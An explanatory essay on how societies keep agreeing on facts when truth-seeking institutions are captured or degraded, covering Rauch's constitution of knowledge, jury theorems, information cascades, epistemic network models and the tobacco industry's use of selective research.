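# Whether people can keep agreeing on facts when truth-seeking institutions fail, and what repairs those institutions

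## What is a truth-seeking institution, and what does it mean for one to be captured?

An epistemic institution is an organisation or lasting practice whose job is to find, check or certify what is true ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Examples include laboratories, courts, statistical offices, drug regulators and newsrooms, as well as practices such as peer review, in which researchers criticise a colleague's paper before a journal publishes it. People depend on these institutions for most of what they believe about the wider world, but the institutions sometimes put out falsehoods. This is one of the main practical concerns of social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another.

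### Knowing things second-hand

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything a person believes because somebody else said or wrote it. For example, people rely on testimony to know that consumer prices in the United States rose by 3 percent over the past year. Nobody can observe this themselves, because a shopper sees only individual prices, such as the price of eggs in one shop.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a federal agency, collects tens of thousands of prices every month from shops, landlords and service businesses. The Census Bureau, a different agency, asks households what they spend money on, and the BLS uses the answers to decide how much weight to give items such as rent and shoes. BLS economists look into odd price changes, such as one that might come from a smaller cereal box. Statisticians then combine the prices and weights into the Consumer Price Index, which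 the BLS releases at a time announced well in advance. Reporters write about the index, and outside economists read the published methods, compare the index with other price series, and complain in public if something looks wrong.

So the newspaper reader relies on hundreds of strangers, who also rely on each other. None of them knows the inflation rate first-hand, since the interviewer may not know the index formula and the statistician has never been to the shop.

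The law ties the yearly adjustment of federal food aid to this index, according to Brookings' *Around the halls the cost of compromising federal data*. If officials faked a low figure, families, including Social Security recipients, would receive too little. Gilman argues in *Dictatorships & Data Standards, Revisited* that neutral statistics also let citizens connect what they see locally to a shared picture of the country. Without them, a tenant whose rent has doubled has little way of knowing whether everyone else's has too.

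*Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett, 2015) distinguishes two aims a rational person might have. One is to believe whatever is most probable on all the evidence, including the word of authorities. The other, which Everett calls autonomy, is to believe only what objective evidence and argument support, even if the resulting beliefs are less accurate. Someone who followed autonomy strictly, and so took nobody's word for anything, would have almost no opinion about national inflation. Some people have to reason this way some of the time, or nobody would ever catch an authority's mistakes. But on most subjects it is sensible for most people to rely on a good source, which raises the question of what makes a source good.

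### Rauch's constitution of knowledge

One influential answer comes from Jonathan Rauch, a journalist and senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Rauch (2018), in *The Constitution of Knowledge*, an essay he followed with a 2021 book of the same name, starts from the observation that people have no direct access to a world independent of their senses, and that feeling certain proves nothing. For public purposes, he suggests, reality is the set of propositions that people have validated in some way and that nobody has yet debunked. This definition depends on how propositions are validated, a task that societies have given to oracles, priests and government ministries. Rauch favours a decentralised community, including scientists, journalists, judges and intelligence analysts, whose members look for each other's errors.

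The title is an analogy with the US Constitution. Peer review and replication (repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds) serve as checks and balances, and specialisation as the separation of powers.

Rauch pictures the process as a funnel. Anyone can propose an idea at the wide end, but it then meets people who can reject it, such as a reporter's editor, a journal's referees or a rival laboratory. In the Mercatus Center interview *Defending the Constitution of Knowledge*, he described each of these as a node in a network that evaluates ideas and passes some of them on. Ideas that pass many of these checks count as knowledge until someone overturns them. There is no single gatekeeper, since a paper that one journal rejects can go to another. The community ignores bad ideas rather than jailing people for them.

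This depends on two rules, which Rauch (2021) calls "No final say" and "No personal authority" in *It's the Institutions, Stupid*. The first means that any claim might be wrong, so no person or faction may close the debate. The second means that a check has to work for anybody who performs it, so rank, faith or identity cannot settle a question. The BLS is a fair example of both. It revises its monthly job estimates as late survey replies come in. Its commissioner has no part in producing those estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025).

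Neither rule requires people to be modest or fair-minded. Rauch thinks stubborn people are useful because they push their ideas hard, and that people who cannot see their own biases are quite good at spotting an opponent's. But the system does need a mixture of biases. In a 2025 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 287*), he said that diversity of viewpoint is necessary, along with free speech and what he calls the discipline of fact, the demanding procedures a claim must survive.

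Rauch thinks a free society needs "a critical mass" of people to agree on how to tell truth from falsehood, and on who does this. He thinks politicians are not quite right when they say a republic cannot work without shared facts, because people will always disagree, even about core facts, and their disagreements drive inquiry. Two economists can dispute whether a minimum wage destroys jobs and still agree on which studies would settle it.

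This requires less than agreement on every fact, but it is still demanding, because agreeing on who does the checking means trusting particular bodies, and people fight about which ones to trust. Rauch also concedes, in the conversation with Rutt, that a democracy is in trouble when its citizens cannot agree on certain facts, such as who won an election.

Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, accepts that credible facts depend on prior agreement about how to find them, but doubts that one method works everywhere. She writes that Americans favour open, adversarial contests and experts with formal credentials, but that these contests often fail to reach a conclusion. Many European countries, she finds, are more willing to let experts from opposing interests negotiate in private, which more often ends in consensus. If Jasanoff is right, a society has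 to reach agreement on method through politics, and telling doubters that they are ignorant of science won't produce that agreement.

### The critics, and Rauch's reply

Several of Rauch's critics mostly accept his rules but doubt that today's institutions follow them. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, agreed that trolls and online mobs do damage but saw more danger in "the rot from within," citing universities that inflate grades and tolerate weak disciplines, and newspapers that found a business model in opposing Donald Trump. He concluded that reviving Rauch's system will take new institutions.

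A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books suggested how such corruption could last. Markets tend to weed out people who are deluded about the world, but academics advance when other academics approve and cite their papers. A whole field can therefore test its ideas against elite opinion and never against reality, and no procedure exists to strip its leaders of their prestige. Stephen Downes, a writer on education, made the related point that scientific societies fail when they represent only vested interests. Frenkiewich (2021), in *Jeff Frenkiewich reviews The Constitution of Knowledge*, objected from the left that who gets heard in the network at all depends on power, and that Rauch offers the unheard little beyond advice to keep pressing.

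The common worry is that the people who run these filters may approve their friends' work and block their rivals'. This is probably a more serious problem in fields whose claims nobody outside can test. In other fields, outsiders can eventually see the errors. A profession that misjudges a vaccine will sooner or later face sick patients, and shoppers would notice if an official price index strayed far enough from their bills.

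Rauch's book describes the error-hunting network as "the only legitimate validator of knowledge" for public purposes. In The Bulwark's *The Limits of Liberal Science*, the reviewer could not square this with his praise of pluralism. Scientists once supplied arguments for slavery and eugenics, and moral reasoning and political action from outside the network defeated those arguments, usually long before scientists discarded them. Rauch's claim does not extend to private belief, but the reviewer still feared a technocracy that treats dissidents as threats. In an interview with Wilson for the Academe Blog, Rauch also conceded that no clear line separates marginalising bad ideas from the "cancelling" he deplores.

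Rauch's main reply, in the Mercatus Center interview, is that people should trust the system without trusting every answer it produces, and should judge it by whether it corrects its errors. He pointed to the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Many journalists wrongly dismissed it as a crank idea, but others kept working on it, and the press then held a long public post-mortem. He also asks critics which other country's or era's institutions they would rather have. He blamed the loss of trust more on a fifty-year campaign against institutions, begun on the left and taken up by the right, than on the institutions' own failures. But when his interviewer cited a poll in which 8 of 326 experimental social psychologists were conservative, Rauch conceded that people who share a bias cannot check it, and that the public stops trusting a body that seems to have only one point of view.

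The error-correction test is a good one, but one example of a correction doesn't show that an institution passes it, because the errors that matter most are those nobody has found yet. The question about other eras shows at most that the alternatives were worse. The fifty-year campaign, if it happened as Rauch describes, would explain why people distrust institutions, but not show whether the institutions deserve it.

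### Capture, degradation and distrust

Arguments about failing institutions often run together three conditions that need separate names.

An institution is captured when a party gains enough control over it that its output serves that party's interest instead of accuracy. A government that orders its statisticians to report low inflation has captured the statistics office. Degradation means that an institution's output becomes less reliable without anyone steering it, usually because of bad incentives or lack of resources. If a legislature cuts the statistics office's budget and the staff collect fewer prices, the inflation figures become less accurate, though nobody chose the direction of the errors. Distrust means that people stop believing the institution, whether or not its output has changed.

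Capture and degradation can be hard to tell apart from outside. A captured office makes errors that favour whoever controls it, while a degraded one may err in all directions. But degradation can also push errors in one direction without anyone controlling them, as when journals that prefer striking results publish too many exaggerated ones. The distinction matters because more money will not free a captured office, and legal independence will not help one that cannot afford to collect its data.

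A recent case shows how distrust can grow without proof of either. On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after the bureau published large revisions to its job estimates. The administration said she had made the revisions to embarrass him, but she could not have done so, given what the American Statistical Association reports about the commissioner's role. The economist Jason Furman warned in the New York Times the same day that the firing would damage trust in a widely trusted process (*Why Trump's Firing of the B.L.S. Commissioner Is So Damaging*, 2025). *The Value of Reliable Statistics* reports that measures of economic policy uncertainty rose sharply afterwards. The firing may also have made capture easier, since later commissioners know they could lose their jobs over unwelcome numbers. In 2018 Rauch guessed that the BLS and similar agencies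 would stand their ground when attacked. Even if the staff do, that would protect the accuracy of the figures without ensuring that people believe them.

### How trust turns evidence into agreement

A little probability makes the connection between reliability, trust and agreement exact. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, as a number from 0 to 1. The same thing can be put as odds: a credence of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3, one part for the claim and three against. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the new odds after the evidence arrives:

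new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a credence of 0.25 that inflation fell last year. The statistics office then reports that it fell. Ana thinks the office is competent and honest, and that it reports a fall 90 percent of the time when inflation fell and 10 percent of the time when it did not. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, so her odds go from 1:3 to 9:3 and her credence rises to 0.75. Ben thinks the office takes orders and would have reported a fall whatever happened. For him the likelihood ratio is 1, so his credence stays at 0.25.

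They started out in agreement, read the same report, and did the arithmetic correctly, but they reached very different conclusions because their opinions of the office differed.

Suppose Ben is right. The report may still be true, because a captured office has no reason to lie when the truth suits the people who control it. But it is no evidence either way, because the office would report a fall whether or not inflation fell. If everyone reasons as Ana does, they will all move to 0.75 even in years when inflation rose. A degraded office is somewhere between a reliable one and a captured one. If it reports a fall 60 percent of the time when inflation fell and 40 percent of the time when it did not, the ratio is 1.5, and Ana should move only to about 0.33.

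Crossing reliability with trust gives four situations, each with its own questions.

| | People trust the institution | People distrust the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Its output is reliable | Wide agreement, mostly on things that are true. How can anyone tell this from agreement that people reached by copying one another? | Disagreement, although good evidence is there for everyone. Why do people given the same evidence stop agreeing? |
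| Its output is unreliable | A false consensus. How do money, careers and governments produce one, and do scientists correct it? | Disagreement, with no good common source. Whom should an outsider believe, and can rival institutions, crowds or markets fill the gap? |

The table treats trust as uniform, but usually part of the public believes an institution and part does not, and the two groups disagree about the facts as a result. The table also doesn't show how similar a sound office and a captured one look to citizens who trust them. In both cases, they see a published figure that nearly everyone accepts. A false consensus can therefore last a long time, because few people have a reason to check it. People who distrust the office do have a reason to check, but even if they are right that it is captured, they still have to find out the inflation rate some other way.

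## When does agreement among many people count as evidence?

Someone who cannot check a claim can see how many other people accept it. How strongly their agreement supports the claim depends on how they came to agree. Mathematicians have studied this question since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority vote is.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

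Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives his two assumptions in modern form. The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. The second is that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no information about whether another is. If both hold, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer by majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

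Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, slightly better than one voter alone. With 101 voters, a correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so the same calculation adds up every case from 51 to 101:

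P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k = 51 to 101, = 0.979

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. Each voter is a mediocre judge, but the crowd reaches the right answer about 98 percent of the time because the voters' mistakes mostly cancel out.

A group of weak judges can be reliable if it is large enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority is right more than 80 percent of the time with 17 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, or with 1,771 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time. But when voters are each wrong more often than right, the majority is even less reliable than a single voter. If 101 voters are each right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the truth is counterintuitive, the majority is right just 2.1 percent of the time.

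Now suppose that 20 of the 101 always vote for the false answer, while the other 81 are as accurate as before. A correct majority still needs 51 votes, all of which must come from the 81. On average they supply only 48.6. The probability that they supply at least 51 is 0.336, so the majority is now right about a third of the time. The 20 have this effect without persuading anybody, and it is the same whether they were bribed or learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

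### When people make the same mistake

Real voters are rarely independent, even if they never speak to each other. A secret ballot stops one juror from copying another, but all twelve have heard the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness lied, many of them will make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other influences that voters can share, including methods, concepts and even the heat in the room.

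Shared evidence can make a majority much less reliable. Suppose that in three cases out of four the evidence is sound and each voter is right 70 percent of the time, while in the fourth it is misleading and each voter is right only 30 percent of the time. Each voter is then right 60 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98 percent of the time. Here it is right only about 75 percent of the time, because it nearly always gets the sound cases right and the misleading ones wrong. Adding a million voters would not help, because they would see the same evidence.

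Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call Condorcet's independence assumption "notoriously violated" and proved a more modest theorem for cases where it fails. Large crowds are still fallible, but they do better than small groups, provided that people are more often in a position to judge well than badly.

When people talk before voting, they come to rely on the same sources, which makes their errors more alike. But they also learn from each other, which makes them better judges. A jury may therefore gain more from deliberating than it loses, so greater independence is not always better.

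Shared error also explains why perfect agreement can be suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups, in which witnesses try to identify the person they saw commit a crime. Based on earlier experiments, they used a 52 percent chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect, and they estimated the chance of picking an innocent one at about 13 percent. They supposed that 1 percent of line-ups are botched, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness in a botched line-up has a 90 percent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

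If a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before a line-up, three witnesses who all pick him raise the probability of guilt to about 94 percent. If ten out of ten pick him, the probability is only about 59 percent. Ten fallible witnesses would hardly ever all pick even a guilty man in a fair line-up, so their unanimity is mostly evidence that something went wrong with the procedure. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him to death. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how often line-ups fail and how badly, but any shared failure that makes everyone agree limits what unanimity can prove.

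### Information cascades

People also lose independence when they copy one another, which can happen even when they are reasoning well. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch separately published another that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices a person has seen outweigh the person's own evidence, making it sensible to copy.

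Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt devised a version that uses an urn. The Noisy Channel's *information cascades revisited* (2012) quotes a textbook's description of it. The urn holds three marbles, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal probability. Students take turns drawing a marble, looking at it privately, putting it back, and guessing aloud which colour is in the majority. Later students hear the earlier guesses but don't see the marbles others drew.

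Suppose the urn is mostly red, but the first student happens to draw blue.

1. The first student has no other information and guesses blue. Everyone can work out that the marble was blue.
2. The second student also draws blue and guesses blue. Had the marble been red, the evidence would have been tied, and we can assume that a student in that position goes with their own marble. So everyone can work out this marble too.
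3. The third student draws red. A blue marble is twice as likely from a mostly blue urn as from a mostly red one, so each blue draw doubles the odds of blue and each red draw halves them. Two blues and a red leave odds of 2 to 1 for blue, and the student guesses blue.
4. The fourth student realises that the third would have guessed blue with either marble, and so learns nothing from that guess. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also guesses blue, as does everyone afterwards.

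The chance that the first two draws both mislead is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, according to slides from Jackson State University (2015). If the first two students disagree, their guesses cancel out and the process starts again with the third, so a wrong cascade can also begin later. Overall, a wrong cascade forms one time in five. A visitor who hears a thousand students in a row guess blue should therefore be only 80 percent confident that the urn is mostly blue, the same as if they had seen two blue marbles. If the students had shown their marbles instead of announcing guesses, the majority colour among 101 draws would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

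In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided people toss a coin, which makes early choices less informative. If p is the chance that one person's own evidence points the right way, the chance of ending in a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). For people who are right 60 percent of the time, like Condorcet's voters, this gives 63 percent. So 101 of them choosing one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, do barely better than one person alone. If they voted independently instead, the majority would be right 98 percent of the time.

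Cascades start easily because one color needs a lead of only two guesses. In the urn example, the chance that none has begun after ten students is below 2 percent. Cascades also break easily, because the evidence behind them still amounts to only two marbles however many people have joined. In an example from Dartmouth, student 51 draws red and breaks the rules by showing the marble to student 52, who also draws red. Student 52 now knows of two reds against the two original blues, and so has no more reason to guess blue than red, despite fifty unanimous guesses of blue. By contrast, conformity that rests on punishing dissenters tends to get stronger as more people join.

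In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) reports that groups in laboratory experiments waste much of the information their members hold, as the theory predicts, but individuals fit the theory less well. Some stick with their own marble when they should copy, which helps the people who guess after them. But people also fail to notice that the later guesses in a cascade carry no information, and in one experiment, evidence strong enough to break a cascade did not always break it. Real cascades may be harder to break than the theory suggests if people mistake a long line of followers for a large body of evidence.

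The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. One remedy is for people to share their evidence as well as their conclusions. Another is for a few people to ignore what others chose. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that a group can avoid permanent error if its members occasionally act only on their own information, even if they do so less often as more people make their choices.

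### When scientists share their evidence

Scientists can make this sort of error even when they publish their data. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced a model in which people share all their results with their neighbours, and in 2007 Zollman applied it to science. He found that a community in the model can settle on the wrong answer even when every result is genuine and everyone draws sensible conclusions from it.

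*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time and that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. It is in fact slightly better. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better. In every round, doctors whose credence is above 0.5 give their patients the new drug, and the others give the old one. All the doctors then use Bayes' rule to update their credences on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and start another round.

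Only patients who take the new drug provide information about it. If every doctor goes back to the old drug, the evidence stops coming in and the mistake becomes permanent.

Suppose the new drug works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, a bigger difference than Zollman used. A doctor with a credence of 0.6 that it works 60 percent of the time tries it on ten patients, and four recover. The likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, so the doctor's odds fall from 3:2 to 2:3, the credence drops to 0.4, and the doctor gives up on the drug. Even when the drug works 60 percent of the time, four or fewer of ten patients recover in about one trial in six.

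Zollman compared communities of doctors choosing between an old drug and a better new one. In some, every doctor saw everyone's results. Others were sparser, such as a ring in which each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the sparser ones were more likely to agree on the better drug. In a fully connected group, a run of poor results by chance reaches everyone at once and can lead them all to abandon the new drug. In a ring, only a few doctors abandon it, while those further away keep testing and eventually produce results that persuade the others to return to it.

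However, scientists would not necessarily do better alone. O'Connor and Weatherall point out in *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread* that people working alone who start out with a poor opinion of the better option would never see any evidence for it.

Sparse communication also helps in a much narrower range of cases than Zollman first thought. He had written that the ring beats the fully connected group however much the treatments' success rates differ. Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations at each of many settings and found no detectable difference between the two networks across most of the range they tried. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1 percent and the old one's at 50 percent. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and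 disappeared at 52.5 percent. The advantage was also smaller in larger communities. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better drug 100 percent of the time and the fully connected group 99.12 percent, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning the options are nearly equal, the samples are small and few people are working on it. Good data is scarce in those cases, so hiding data would be an odd response. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or that some could keep testing options that look unpromising. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the model.

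### Keeping disagreement alive for long enough

In these models, a community is protected when somebody keeps testing each option until the evidence is good enough to judge it. Philosophers call this transient diversity, because people hold different opinions and try different things for a while before they converge. Research on stomach ulcers may have lacked it. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, recount how researchers once disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study by Palmer convinced the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The acid theory then prevailed until work by Warren and Marshall in the 1980s overturned it. If fewer researchers had heard of Palmer's study, some might have gone on looking for bacteria.

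Experiments with people give the idea mixed support. Derex and Boyd had teams of six solve problems by building on earlier discoveries. Teams in which everyone saw every discovery failed to reach the most advanced solutions, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. Mason and Watts found that sparse connections generally made groups do worse on a different task.

Wu and O'Connor reviewed the ways models have produced this diversity, many of which nobody would want to encourage. Stubbornness, mild confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes), distrust between groups and companies' secrecy about their research can all keep a doubtful theory under consideration long enough to get a proper test. But they also slow everyone down, and too much of any of them can split a community into camps that never agree. In medicine, patients keep receiving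 the worse treatment in the meantime. Industries can also exploit an open disagreement to delay action, which later models study by adding propagandists to the network.

They therefore recommend gentler methods. Public funders could give most of their money to promising ideas and a smaller share to unpopular ones, perhaps by lottery where experts disagree about what is promising. Governments could require companies to share their findings, possibly after a delay. Research communities could include a wider range of people and pay more attention to scholars they now overlook.

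Wu and O'Connor reject general limits on communication but accept temporary ones. Before the Event Horizon Telescope project released its image of a black hole, four teams analyzed the data in isolation, using different methods, and then compared their pictures. Because no team had seen another's picture, the resemblance among the pictures was good evidence that the image was not one team's mistake. But all four used the same telescope data, so comparing their pictures could not have exposed an error in the data.

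### How much a consensus is worth

Agreement is stronger evidence the more independently people reached it and the freer they were to dissent. Suppose a patient thinks a treatment is equally likely to work or not, and that any doctor who examines it is right 60 percent of the time. Each independent opinion in its favour then multiplies the odds that it works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If five doctors examine it separately and all approve, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If fifty doctors approve but forty-eight of them copied the other two, the odds rise only to 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 percent. And if all fifty would have approved whatever they found, because they would have lost their jobs for objecting, the odds stay at 1 to 1. Figures from a statistics office are equally uninformative if it publishes whatever the government wants.

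The patient usually sees only the fifty names. It would help to know how many separate sets of data their opinions rest on, and what happened to the last doctor who objected. Both can be hard to find out, because people seldom say they copied an opinion, and doctors who kept quiet may leave no record of what they thought.

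## How can outside money make honest research mislead?

A company can mislead the public even when every scientist is honest and every published result is genuine. It only has to influence which results people hear about or which scientists can afford to do research, and the tobacco industry did both. Anyone relying on the opinions of fifty doctors therefore also needs to know who chose the studies those doctors saw.

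### The tobacco campaign

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two American surgeons reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and that a landmark article in a leading medical journal confirmed it in 1950. In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, presented the evidence in an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers, and the national newspapers covered the finding heavily.

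The heads of six major US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and agreed in December 1953 to use science to fight the scientific evidence against smoking. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. Its official purpose was to support research on smoking and health, but it mostly looked for, paid for and publicised research that cast doubt on the link with cancer. That year it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable findings and questioned the others. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who reconstructed the campaign from company documents, found that the industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

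Sugar companies had already created a similar research foundation in 1943, and according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director.

It is hard to tell from history alone how much the campaign achieved. Smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave money to politicians, so change might have been slow anyway. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) therefore built a model to test whether the scientific part of the campaign could have worked by itself.

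### A propagandist who never lies

Weatherall and colleagues started from Zollman's model of scientists choosing between an old treatment, which works half the time, and a slightly better new one. They added policy makers, who do no research but listen to some of the scientists and update their credences by Bayes' rule. The policy makers start out sceptical, with credences below 0.5 that the new treatment is better. They also added a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and shows all the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

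The propagandist depends on chance. Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time. A ten-patient study points the wrong way if four or fewer patients recover, which happens with probability

P(misleading) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(10 − i), for i = 0 to 4, = 0.26

So about 26 percent of ten-patient studies mislead, although nobody has done anything wrong. The same calculation gives about 13 percent for hundred-patient studies and less than 0.1 percent for thousand-patient studies.

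Suppose twenty scientists each run a ten-patient study, and 110 of the 200 patients recover. Five of the studies point the wrong way, with four recoveries in each of three studies and three in each of the other two. A reader starts out thinking the treatment is equally likely to work 55 percent or 45 percent of the time. Each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of 55 percent by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11.

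- A reader who sees all twenty studies counts 20 more recoveries than failures. The odds rise to (11/9)^20, or about 55 to 1, and the credence to 98 percent.
- A reader who sees only the five misleading studies counts 18 recoveries and 32 failures. The odds fall to (9/11)^14, or about 0.06 to 1, and the credence to 6 percent.

The second reader's data were all real, but the reader mistakenly treated the five studies as if nobody had picked them. Someone who knew that twenty studies existed, and that the sponsor had shown every one that went badly, could infer that the other fifteen had not, and would end up at about 96 percent.

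In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policy makers often became nearly certain of the falsehood while the scientists all reached the truth. Without the propagandist, the policy makers were usually right, though slightly behind the scientists.

Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists. In the example, an average ten-patient study has one more recovery than failures, while the misleading studies from twenty scientists have a combined total of about 16 more failures than recoveries. A policy maker who hears all the misleading studies from the propagandist must therefore also listen directly to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average. With hundred-patient studies, two scientists would be enough, because each study has an average of ten more recoveries than failures, while the propagandist's total hardly changes. These figures count a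 misleading study twice if the policy maker hears it from both the propagandist and the scientist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without this double counting, which weakened the propagandist but left the overall pattern the same.

A bigger difference between the treatments also helps. If the new one works 70 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of ten-patient studies mislead. Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help, because a policy maker who has time to consult only five learns nothing directly from the rest, while the propagandist has more results to choose from. Sparse communication sometimes helps scientists find the better treatment, but it can also do harm by slowing their agreement, which gives a propagandist who is winning more time to share misleading results.

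### Small studies and balanced reporting

The second part of the tobacco strategy was what Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. The propagandist pays for new studies, runs them exactly as an honest scientist would, and publishes only the ones that come out against the new treatment. How much this achieves depends on how the sponsor divides up the patients. Here are four ways to use 1,000 of them, again with a treatment that works 55 percent of the time:

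| Studies | Share that mislead | Misleading studies to publish, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 patient | 45% | 450 |
| 100 studies of 10 patients | 26% | 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 patients | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1 study of 1,000 patients | under 0.1% | almost none |

The propagandist should therefore run the smallest studies that readers will take seriously. Honest scientists who spread a fixed budget over many small studies also help the propagandist, who can pick out the misleading ones without paying for the research. Weatherall and colleagues argue that this selective sharing is often a better strategy than running studies, because it costs little and the results come from independent scientists whom nobody can accuse of working for the industry. They suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists pool small studies before publishing.

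Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial topics, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. Balanced reporting never made them more accurate.

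In the example, ten-patient studies that favour the new treatment average 6.8 recoveries, and those that go against it average 3.5. A balanced pair, with one of each, therefore averages about 10.3 recoveries among 20 patients, barely more than half, while two studies picked at random average 11. The balanced pair contains only about a quarter as much evidence as the random pair.

### Bias among the scientists themselves

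In the models so far, the propagandist misleads only the audience. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner put the bias inside the scientific community. They added one researcher whose experiments tend to favour the worse option and who never changes, whatever the evidence. The other researchers are honest and take this researcher's results at face value. Holman and Bruner found that such a community never settles on the truth, because the biased researcher keeps producing contrary data.

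They explored two remedies. In the first, honest scientists share their results widely with each other, so that biased results make up a smaller part of what each of them sees. This is the opposite of Zollman's advice. In the second, scientists choose whom to trust and stop listening to colleagues whose results look too improbable. This works better with large studies. If a skewed method makes a treatment with a 55 percent recovery rate look like one with a 45 percent rate, a ten-patient study by the biased researcher will look much like anyone else's, but in a thousand-patient study the gap of about 100 recoveries is obvious. But scientists who are wrong may also find honest results improbable and stop listening to the people who could correct them.

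*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a field can go wrong even when money changes nobody's mind, so removing biased researchers would not solve the whole problem. In its example, cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about how to test a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks.

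Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change when he took industry money, published a lot and gained influence. His method became the default even for scientists without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

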